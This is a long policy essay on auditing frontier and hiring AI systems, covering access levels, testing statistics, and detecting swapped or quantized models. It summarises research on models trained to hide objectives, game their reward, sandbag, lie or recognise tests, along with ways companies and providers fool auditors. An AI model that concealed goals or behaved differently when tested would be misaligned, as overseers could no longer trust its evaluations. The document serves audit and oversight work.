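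| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversight of the other layers, with reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Suppose one control raises an alarm when a model under test contacts an outside server. The internal team would check that the alarm goes off and that somebody responds. The auditor would test it independently, and the board committee would make sure management repaired any fault. Banks divide responsibility for risk in much the same way. The weakness is that the company makes the final decision. If the board decides a fault can wait, nothing in the accord lets anyone overrule it.

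### What the accord leaves undefined about auditors

Besides having the gaps that Desai pointed out in the rules on auditors' qualifications and independence, the accord lets the company choose its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to this because safety claims then rest on the company's own tests or on an assessor it has picked.

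Companies must hire auditors by 31 December, a month before the deadline for writing their own minimum standards for internal controls. An auditor might therefore sign a contract before knowing what standards she will audit against. There is also no deadline for completing the audit.

Even the auditor's task is uncertain. In September, it was to assess whether the controls worked. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls could be an annual review, but monitoring sounds continuous and would need far more people.

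The published commitments also do not specify how much the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read her report, or what happens if she finds a serious fault. The administration has not explained how it will check that companies keep their promises.

As of 6 December, none of the six companies appears to have named the auditor it will hire under the accord. Anthropic already works with METR and Accenture, but it is unclear whether either would count. When the names come out, the scope of each contract will also be worth looking for.

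### Capacity and speed

The practical objection to government examiners is that the US centre is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a requirement for government approval has real force only if the agency can keep pace with every release. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest an average of at least twenty times the centre's annual budget in evaluation capacity each year.

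Money is the easier problem to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their third assurance level would cost several million dollars a year per company, so a budget the size of Britain's should cover all five. The draft Great American AI Act would have provided more, at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

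The shortage of qualified examiners would be harder to fix, but the accord does not solve it either, since six companies looking for auditors by the same date will compete for the same people. Assessment methods are also unsettled, equally so for government and hired testers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge.

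Companies have moved faster than government so far. The accord gave them about three months after signing to hire an auditor. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers could release models until the middle of 2028 without most of its checks. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, which would cover the worst cases if somebody noticed them in time.

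Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules will always lag behind the technology, and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would adapt faster. This is an argument against writing detailed tests into law, but not against a law that gives an agency power to demand access and revise its own tests. Anthropic's draft lacks that flexibility, which is one of its main faults.

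### Capture and secrecy

Each side objects to who would control the other's examiners. A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who is too strict. A government examiner does not depend on the company for work, but does answer to political leaders. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more money and influence.

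Voters cannot judge a regulator that keeps its rules and results secret, which seriously weakens the claim that governments answer to voters. By contrast, the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. On present evidence, the public learned more in 2026 about the risks inside frontier companies from METR's reports and the companies' own disclosures than from the government centre that tests their models.

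A law could require the examiner to publish which model it tested, how much time and what access it had, and whether it recommended release, while keeping dangerous details secret. It could also give the head of the examining body a fixed term, so that a president could not remove her for an unwelcome result. The same publication rule would work for auditors under the accord, and companies could adopt it in their first contracts without waiting for Congress.

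## How much an examiner must be able to see before release

An examiner who checks a system before release sees only what the company shows her. She wants deep access because a fault may lie in a part she cannot reach. The company worries about its trade secrets, its security and the privacy of the people whose data it holds. The CV company's logs, for example, would be very useful to an examiner, but they contain applications from people who never agreed to let her see them.

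Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts from companies, government and civil society, then set out the security fears about outside access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. The British defence think tank RUSI published the work with Google's support. An outsider might copy a model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or find ways round its safeguards. A thief might steal the outsider's password, or the outsider's account might keep working after the contract ends. Some of these dangers are hypothetical, but the whole of Meta's LLaMA model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta gave it to approved outside researchers in February 2023.

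Examiners can point to investigations that companies kept narrow. OpenAI's agents carried out one of the break-ins of summer 2026, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, by Goyal, Cen and Ho, describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

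### Kinds of access

Software testers have long classified access by how much of a program's inner workings a tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this classification to AI and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers background information about a system.

| Access | What the examiner gets | What she can do with it |
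|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She sends inputs and sees outputs | Measure behaviour on the cases she chooses |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as the probability the model gave each word | Measure more precisely with fewer queries |
| White-box | The model's weights and all its internal activity, with the ability to retrain it | Calculate attacks from the model's own workings, and look for hidden abilities |
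| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, internal test results and help from staff | Decide where to test, and trace a fault to the decision that caused it |

Researchers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count some fine-tuning as grey-box and include a model's raw written reasoning in black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put raw reasoning one level higher. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw as well as the access label.

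Time matters too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, though evaluators in 2025 often had only days. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that is. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

- Black-box access with basic information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- Grey-box access with more detailed information, for models that are much more capable than the last.
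- White-box access with full information, for the largest jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the result.

These levels describe only what an evaluator receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels described earlier grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

The CV company can't offer white-box access to the language model it uses, because it only licenses the model. If an auditor needed to see the model's internals, the developer would have to agree. Most small vendors are in the same position, so in practice their audits depend on how much an auditor can learn without seeing the model's internals.

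### What outputs alone can establish

Suppose the CV system shortlists about half of all applicants, and an auditor wants to measure the gap between the shares of men and women it shortlists. If she runs n applications from each group, the margin of error on the gap, at 95% confidence, is about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n). For a margin of 5 percentage points, she needs about 770 applications per group.

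Software can easily process that many applications, but the result still has a margin of error of 5 points either way. If the auditor measures a gap of 3 points in men's favour, the true gap could be anywhere from 8 points in men's favour to 2 points in women's. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 applications per group, and narrowing it to 1 point takes about 19,200. An auditor would need about 1.9 million applications from each group to show that a gap of 4.9 points is below a limit of 5. She also needs a separate sample for every group she wants to report on. Comparing men and women in each of six kinds of job, to within 5 points, takes about 9,200 applications in total.

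The examiner can do this with less work by using pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex. If the decision changes in about 10% of pairs, about 150 pairs are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. But the pairs test only the signs she thinks to change. The CV system already removes names and photographs, so she would have to vary details such as membership of a women's football team, and she might not think of maternity leave.

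A different calculation applies to rare failures. Suppose the auditor runs n tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the highest failure rate still plausible after a clean run. After 1,000 clean tests, the system could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would mean 3,000 mistakes a year if it reads a million applications. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

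Both calculations hold only if the tests resemble real use, so they don't cover failures that somebody triggers on purpose. If one hidden sentence in a CV always puts the applicant at the top of the list, no random sample of honest CVs will reveal it, however large. As Casper and colleagues put it, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

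*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen co-wrote, defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it gives evidence about the particular system under examination, carries less risk than deeper access, and works whatever is inside the system. AI also suits this kind of test because an auditor can easily query it repeatedly. The paper goes too far in claiming that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, since the auditor may have the wrong version or unrealistic inputs. But the case for black-box access is strong for measuring an average, such as the shortlisting gap.

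### Exchanging access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They built artificial auditors, which they call probes. A probe is a small neural network that receives information from the system under examination and gives a verdict. The researchers varied three things:

- **Access.** The probe began with the system's output alone. It then also received the numerical score or word probabilities behind the output, and then the activity of the system's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.
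- **Data.** The probe learned from more or fewer queries to the system.
- **Computing power.** The probe itself had more or fewer adjustable parameters.

They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks. In the first, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a system's average predictions for two groups. In the second, it had to detect manipulation, where a developer answers a query with the system's response to a different input. In the third, it had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

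For the second and third tasks, they scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Task | Systems examined | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe | Effect of deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 4 to 10 percentage points, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Error falls by 1 to 3 points |
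| Spot a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Helps up to about 100 queries per system | Rarely helps | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Spot a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 when data is plentiful | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less |

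The fairness result makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs. Computing power may have mattered partly because the method required the probe to learn how to estimate a gap, while a human auditor with 770 applications per group can subtract one rate from the other.

A probe that saw only the final yes or no detected swapped answers no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. This is a serious problem for an auditor who emails CVs to a company and receives scores back. If the company sends the score of a different, similar-looking applicant, the auditor can't tell from the score. Internal signals help because they carry traces of the input the system actually processed. The layer nearest the input added a good deal here, although it added almost nothing in lie detection. An auditor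 who runs the system herself has less need to check for swaps, provided she has the right system.

The lie-detection test used replies from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, a probe scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. The need for access also varied by model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule based on tests of Gemma could give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

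The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one unfamiliar kind, the model denied knowing an answer after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model changed its answer under pressure, and on these lies the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, and for some lies so did more access. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of the deception. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should therefore say which kinds of lie she tested it on.

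A company and an auditor can therefore sometimes negotiate over access. If the claim is about fairness, the company could keep its model's internals private and pay for many more queries. But for swapped answers, no number of queries would make up for missing internal signals. Charnock and colleagues also accept that one kind of access can partly make up for another, but they doubt that data and documents could replace white-box access in a search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

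The figures should not go into a contract. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, and the third used benchmark transcripts. The trade-off charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which somewhat overstates how well an auditor would do in practice. The method is more useful, since anyone with full access to a system could use it to find out what an auditor with less access would miss.

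### Looking for what a model hides

The argument for white-box access is strongest when an examiner is looking for rare or concealed behaviour. Casper and colleagues give several reasons. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring back a dangerous ability that safety training had only suppressed. An auditor with internal access can also study the parts of a system separately. From outside, she may not know whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

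White-box access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The same test would work less well for sex discrimination in CV screening. A language model that reads a whole CV probably registers many signs of the applicant's sex, and finding them would not show that the model uses them against her.

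In a 2025 "auditing game", Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that found the objective had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a small sample, and the experiment does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

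Later evidence complicates these findings. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong. They counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

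With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped with some models, but none matched the best black-box tools overall. One white-box tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. It led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

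Access to a model's internals can still help. A tool that looks for recognisable concepts inside a model raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But the agent, which ran on a fairly small model, often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and the same tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of any kind improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

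Sheshadri and colleagues' findings weaken the simple claim that more access means a better audit. Raw internal data takes skill and time to interpret, and an auditor with five days may do better with a good query interface. But the best black-box tools worked because the auditor could remove the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply. A customer's chat window doesn't allow this, so companies have to build an interface that does.

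### What designers must provide

Many of these things are cheap if a company plans for them and expensive if it has to reconstruct them when the auditor arrives.

The procedure that Kim and colleagues designed is a good guide to the documentation an examiner should collect. It covers a system from the decision to use AI through data, modelling and testing to deployment and monitoring. A chart shows who is responsible for each stage, so the examiner knows whom to question. The code she collects includes the code used to analyse the company's test results. The procedure grades process and outcome separately, so she asks whether the team studied how people did the job before and also whether the AI system fits into that work.

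The CV company could keep a file for each release with the same stages. If the company claims that men and women get similar scores, the file should list the version tested, the set of CVs, the script that calculated the gap and the person who can explain it. It should also include tests that went badly. Charnock and colleagues describe a much more limited form of disclosure, in which a company gives only yes-or-no assurances about its internal tests. OpenAI once gave METR such an assurance, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. An auditor can do little with this kind of assurance except quote it, but with the full test reports she could check whether the company had tried hard enough to find the problem.

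Good documentation also saves auditors time. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right fine-tuning settings, which an auditor without documentation would have to rediscover.

**Frozen test versions.** The auditor needs a copy of the system that stays the same until she has finished, and that the company can restore if somebody wants to repeat the test. For the CV system, the company must freeze the model, the written instructions, the filter, the settings and the database of qualifications. Otherwise someone might add a foreign university to the database halfway through the audit and change the scores. If the model's supplier replaces models without keeping the old ones, the CV company should negotiate for a fixed version before it signs the contract.

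A model can change a great deal during a 20-day evaluation, so the frozen version the auditor tests may differ from the one the company releases. The company should give the auditor a list of changes made since the freeze and allow a few days to repeat the most important tests on the version it plans to release.

**Switchable safeguards.** Evaluators of frontier models ask for versions without safety training and for a way to turn filters on and off. Otherwise, a model that seems unable to help with a cyberattack may only be behind a good filter. The same switch is useful for the CV system. Suppose the shortlisting gap is 1 point with the name-and-photograph filter on and 9 points with it off. The system passes only because of the filter, so the auditor should spend much of her time trying to get names past it. If the gap is 1 point either way, the filter matters less. The company should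 offer the switch only in the test copy, so that nobody can turn off the live product's safeguards by mistake.

A customer's account is usually too limited for an audit. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits may prevent statistically meaningful results, and an auditor who needs to test 9,200 applications can't practically enter them one at a time. The interface should accept large batches, return each application's score and rank, and let the auditor control how much randomness the model uses.

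Seeing word probabilities can greatly reduce the number of times an auditor must query a model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. An auditor who sees only the answers must ask about 750 times to measure this rate to within 1 percentage point. If the interface reports the probability of each word, she can read the rate directly after asking once. However, outsiders can use these probabilities to work out some details of a model's design, so the company may want to limit them to the auditor's account.

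When an examiner needs a model's internals, the company can let her study them without giving her a copy. Casper and colleagues describe a remote interface that runs the examiner's analyses on the company's servers and returns the results. In one version, the examiner develops her tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs the finished tests on the real ones. Designing an interface that is both flexible and safe is still an open problem, because an examiner could reconstruct the weights from some results that look harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a request.

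Instead of using a remote interface, an auditor can work in a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. A secure room gives the auditor more freedom than a remote interface but requires travel and supervision. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs may eventually reduce the need for both. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

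### Matching protection to risk

The precautions a company needs depend on the kind of access it gives. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of each kind as low, medium or high for each danger they identified, and list controls that would reduce that risk.

| What the examiner can do | Dangers rated high | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Query the system | Finding ways round its safeguards | A time limit on attacks, and agreed rules for reporting flaws |
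| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | A secure environment that blocks copying, with a log of every session |
| Change the model | Tampering; removal of safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts the audit | An isolated copy, and accounts that expire automatically |
| See training data | Rivals reconstructing the company's methods; accidental exposure | Approval for each data set, and secure handling |
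| See internal test results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling, and a duty to report leaks |

Letting an auditor change a model carries the most risk overall, and letting her query it or see its test results carries the least. This helps her negotiate for access, because internal test results would tell her a lot about where to look and the company can share them fairly safely. A company that refuses to show them for security reasons should have to explain why ordinary precautions are not enough. Every kind of access carries some risk, though, including from stolen passwords and forgotten accounts.

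The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They do not show how often any of these things happens during an audit, or how much access an auditor should have. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

An auditor needs only modest access to check the CV company's fairness claim: a frozen copy of the system, a batch interface with scores, the filter switch, the documentation and a few hours with the people who built it. She could use invented CVs for most tests and study the real ones on the company's premises. She would need the model's weights only if the results were odd or she suspected that the company was deceiving her. A frontier developer should expect to give much more access if it claims that its model has no hidden dangerous abilities,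 because the model's outputs cannot establish that.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could settle much of this question with larger auditing games. They would plant known faults in a realistic system and randomly assign teams black-box, grey-box or white-box access, with the same time and budget. Some teams would also get documents and interviews. Some systems would have no planted fault, to measure how often each group raised a false alarm.

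The games would have to be much larger than the one in 2025. If white-box teams found a fault 90% of the time and black-box teams 60%, researchers would need about 32 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. AI investigators can repeat one thousands of times, as in *AuditBench*, but researchers would have to check that human experts benefit from the same kinds of access.

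Hurel and colleagues want companies and evaluators to collect data on which security threats occur during audits and which controls work. If companies published how many audits they had hosted, what access they gave and any leaks that followed, insurers and regulators could compare the risk from auditors with the risk from staff and contractors.

A company could also try this on its own product by planting a few faults in the test copy before an audit and giving a sealed list of them to somebody the auditor trusts. In the CV system, one fault might mark down applicants from a particular town, and another might make the system respond to a hidden phrase. If the auditor found the first but missed the second, readers of her report would know which kind of fault her access had let her find, and the company would know what access to offer the next auditor.

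## Whether the system examined is the system in use

An auditor of a hiring system can have all the access she asked for and still mislead the employer who reads her report. She may have tested a different version from the one that scores real applicants, because the company sent her the wrong one by mistake or keeps a fairer one for audits. Or she may have tested the right version, but it behaved differently than it does in use because some part of it detected the test.

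Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of the second problem. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that could tell when a car was in an emissions laboratory. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a test bench. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

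The cars tested were the same as the cars sold, and an inspector comparing their software would have found no difference. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between test and road emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

### A fairer system for the auditor

Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair to the people who check it. In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that software can search for a simple set of rules that mostly agrees with an unfair model but looks fairer. A company could then present those rules as the explanation of its decisions.

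A company can also fairwash the answers themselves, and may need to change only a few. Suppose the CV system shortlists 54% of men and 46% of women, and an auditor submits 1,000 applications from each group. If the company recognises her account, it can reject 40 of the men it would have shortlisted and shortlist 40 of the women it would have rejected. This removes the gap by changing only 4% of the answers, and each changed answer looks plausible by itself.

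*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* treats manipulation as a reason to test the audit evidence itself, and its experiment on swapped answers showed that an auditor can learn little from the answers alone. But she can compare them with answers the company did not know she would see. If she resubmits 75 of the CVs through an ordinary customer's account, she has about a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer the company altered. This works best when the system always gives the same CV the same result. Otherwise, she must allow for normal variation.

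### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did, without anyone having programmed it to. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model may be able to do this because test questions are often tidier than real requests, and because its training data may include many published tests.

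In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. People scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since then, so the best current ones probably score higher than 0.83. The Transluce research described earlier showed that auditors also can't rely on a model's output to show whether it suspects a test.

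A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual, so the auditor needs to measure whether its behaviour changes. For the CV system, she could take real applications the company has already scored, change one detail in each, and see whether the gap between men and women matches the gap on her invented CVs. A large difference between the two gaps would suggest the invented CVs are unrealistic or the model recognises them.

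### Three ways to detect a swap

The following methods check whether the company has swapped the audited system for another. They run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Method | What it shows | What the examiner must still trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical signature | The service in use answers certain questions about as often in each way as the audited model did | The reference answers, and that the provider did not recognise the questions | Small or rare changes, and swaps on other requests |
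| Attestation | Secure hardware loaded the audited weights and software | The hardware's maker, and that nobody has broken the hardware's protection | Anything that runs outside the secure hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this output from this input | The cryptography, and that the proof software describes the model correctly | Anything outside the calculation in the proof |

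None of the three shows that the audited model was safe or fair, since a biased model can have a valid fingerprint too. They also do not detect evaluation awareness, because the same model runs during the test and afterwards.

### Statistical signatures

If someone repeatedly asks a language model to name a bird, it will favour certain birds, and another model will favour different ones. The frequencies of such answers form a statistical signature. An auditor can record the audited model's signature, put the same questions to the service that customers use, and test whether the frequencies match.

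Suppose the audited model answers "robin" 60% of the time, and a substitute does so 50% of the time. Writing these rates as p₀ and p₁, the number of repeats the auditor needs is about

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

which comes to about 190. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly accusing an honest company to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the substitute. The formula assumes that the auditor already knows the 60% almost exactly. If she has to estimate it from a similar number of repeats, she needs about 390 from each system.

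A partial swap is much harder to notice. If the company sends only a tenth of its requests to the substitute, the rate of "robin" falls from 60% to 59%, and the auditor needs about 19,000 repeats.

Using several questions makes the test more efficient. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the service five multiple-choice questions, 50 times each. They tried every pairing of 16 models, with one as the advertised model and another as the substitute. A check cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced, plus at most 96 cents to collect the reference answers.

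For those four models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. This average includes 15 substitutes for every honest service, so false alarms have little effect on it. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged 5% of honest services would still be correct 99.7% of the time.

Miao and colleagues also found that changing the settings can make an honest service fail the check. An auditor should therefore record the signature with the same instructions and settings that customers use.

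To check whether the CV system has changed, an auditor could use borderline applications, such as one that it shortlists in 60% of runs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) supports this approach. When a model runs with little randomness, its output is very sensitive to small changes in the model if the input leaves its two most likely next words nearly tied. The researchers tried this method on 131 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests for a model), and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

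*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial swaps. The auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable each answer from the service would be under that model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the probabilities of all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few very improbable answers. The test corrects for the general shift and counts the answers that are still unusually improbable.

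When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. In one of the other three, it never detected the swap. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. The method is promising, but an auditor needs the claimed model's weights to use it.

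### Substitution in commercial services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published.

Such a difference doesn't prove that the provider used another model. The provider may have changed the settings, added a hidden watermark to the text, or saved money through quantization, which means storing the model's weights with fewer digits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether an outsider can detect quantization depends on the model and the questions. Quantization matters for an audit even when the provider isn't trying to deceive anyone, because the examiner may have tested the more precise version.

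The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. In a trial with known models, the check wrongly flagged 3% of genuine cases and missed 5% of substitutes, so errors in the check are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

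The most worrying result may be for a model that passed the identity check. On all three services, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, although one match was loose. But it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. An auditor who checked only the model's identity would have missed this drop in accuracy, which could matter greatly to patients.

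A more recent check of mainstream providers found far fewer mismatches. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers. Parikh asked each endpoint up to 96 questions, such as "Name a smell", four times each, for a total of $7.20. The answers from 92 endpoints matched the advertised model better than any other model.

In one of the other four mismatches, a provider sold Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the model's three replies identified it as Gemma, and the bills counted text the way Gemma does. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the billing. The endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter within a week of Parikh reporting the problem. Another mismatch was probably the right model with its reasoning mode turned off. Two remained unexplained, including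 one on the developer's own service.

The CV company might substitute a different model itself, or its supplier might do so without the company's knowledge. If the company buys access to its language model through a reseller, it may sincerely tell the auditor that it uses one model when the reseller supplies another. The auditor should therefore check the supplier's service too.

Providers can also cheat on these tests by sending likely test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes. If the questions are public, a provider can recognise them with a simple list. Secret questions help, as they do in certification, but only if auditors send them from ordinary accounts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several methods against quantization, random substitution and attempts to evade tests,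 and suggests that secure hardware could provide stronger evidence.

### Attestation with secure hardware

With attestation, the examiner no longer has to infer the model's identity from its answers. During the audit, she records a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. The live service then runs in secure hardware, which isolates a program so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change it. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software that starts up, and that software calculates one of the weights it loads. The chip signs both fingerprints with a secret key. The employer's computer can check the signature and compare the weights' fingerprint with the one in the audit report.

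Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that covers the audit as well as later use:

1. The company loads its encrypted model into secure hardware, and the auditor loads her encrypted tests. Neither has to show them to the other.
2. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the tests to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
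3. When a customer uses the service, the hardware checks that the model's fingerprint matches the log. It returns each answer with a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the question and the answer.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It was slow because it used ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on an AI chip.

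Newer AI chips have secure modes of their own, which cost much less to use. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single Nvidia H100. Turning on secure mode cut the number of tokens processed per second by about 15% for one model and 17% for the other. (They report 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the lower speed.)

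In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential computing slowed the newer B200 chip by only 1–3% when engineers had configured the software well, and by 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection could be broken. The slowdown no longer seems to be a good reason for a large provider to refuse attestation.

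Availability is a bigger obstacle. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out secure hardware but do not offer this kind of attestation through their main AI services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document it for theirs. Providers could offer it within two or three years if a regulator required it, because most of the equipment already exists. Until then, the CV company could run a model with published weights on rented secure hardware, but it can't attest a model that someone else runs.

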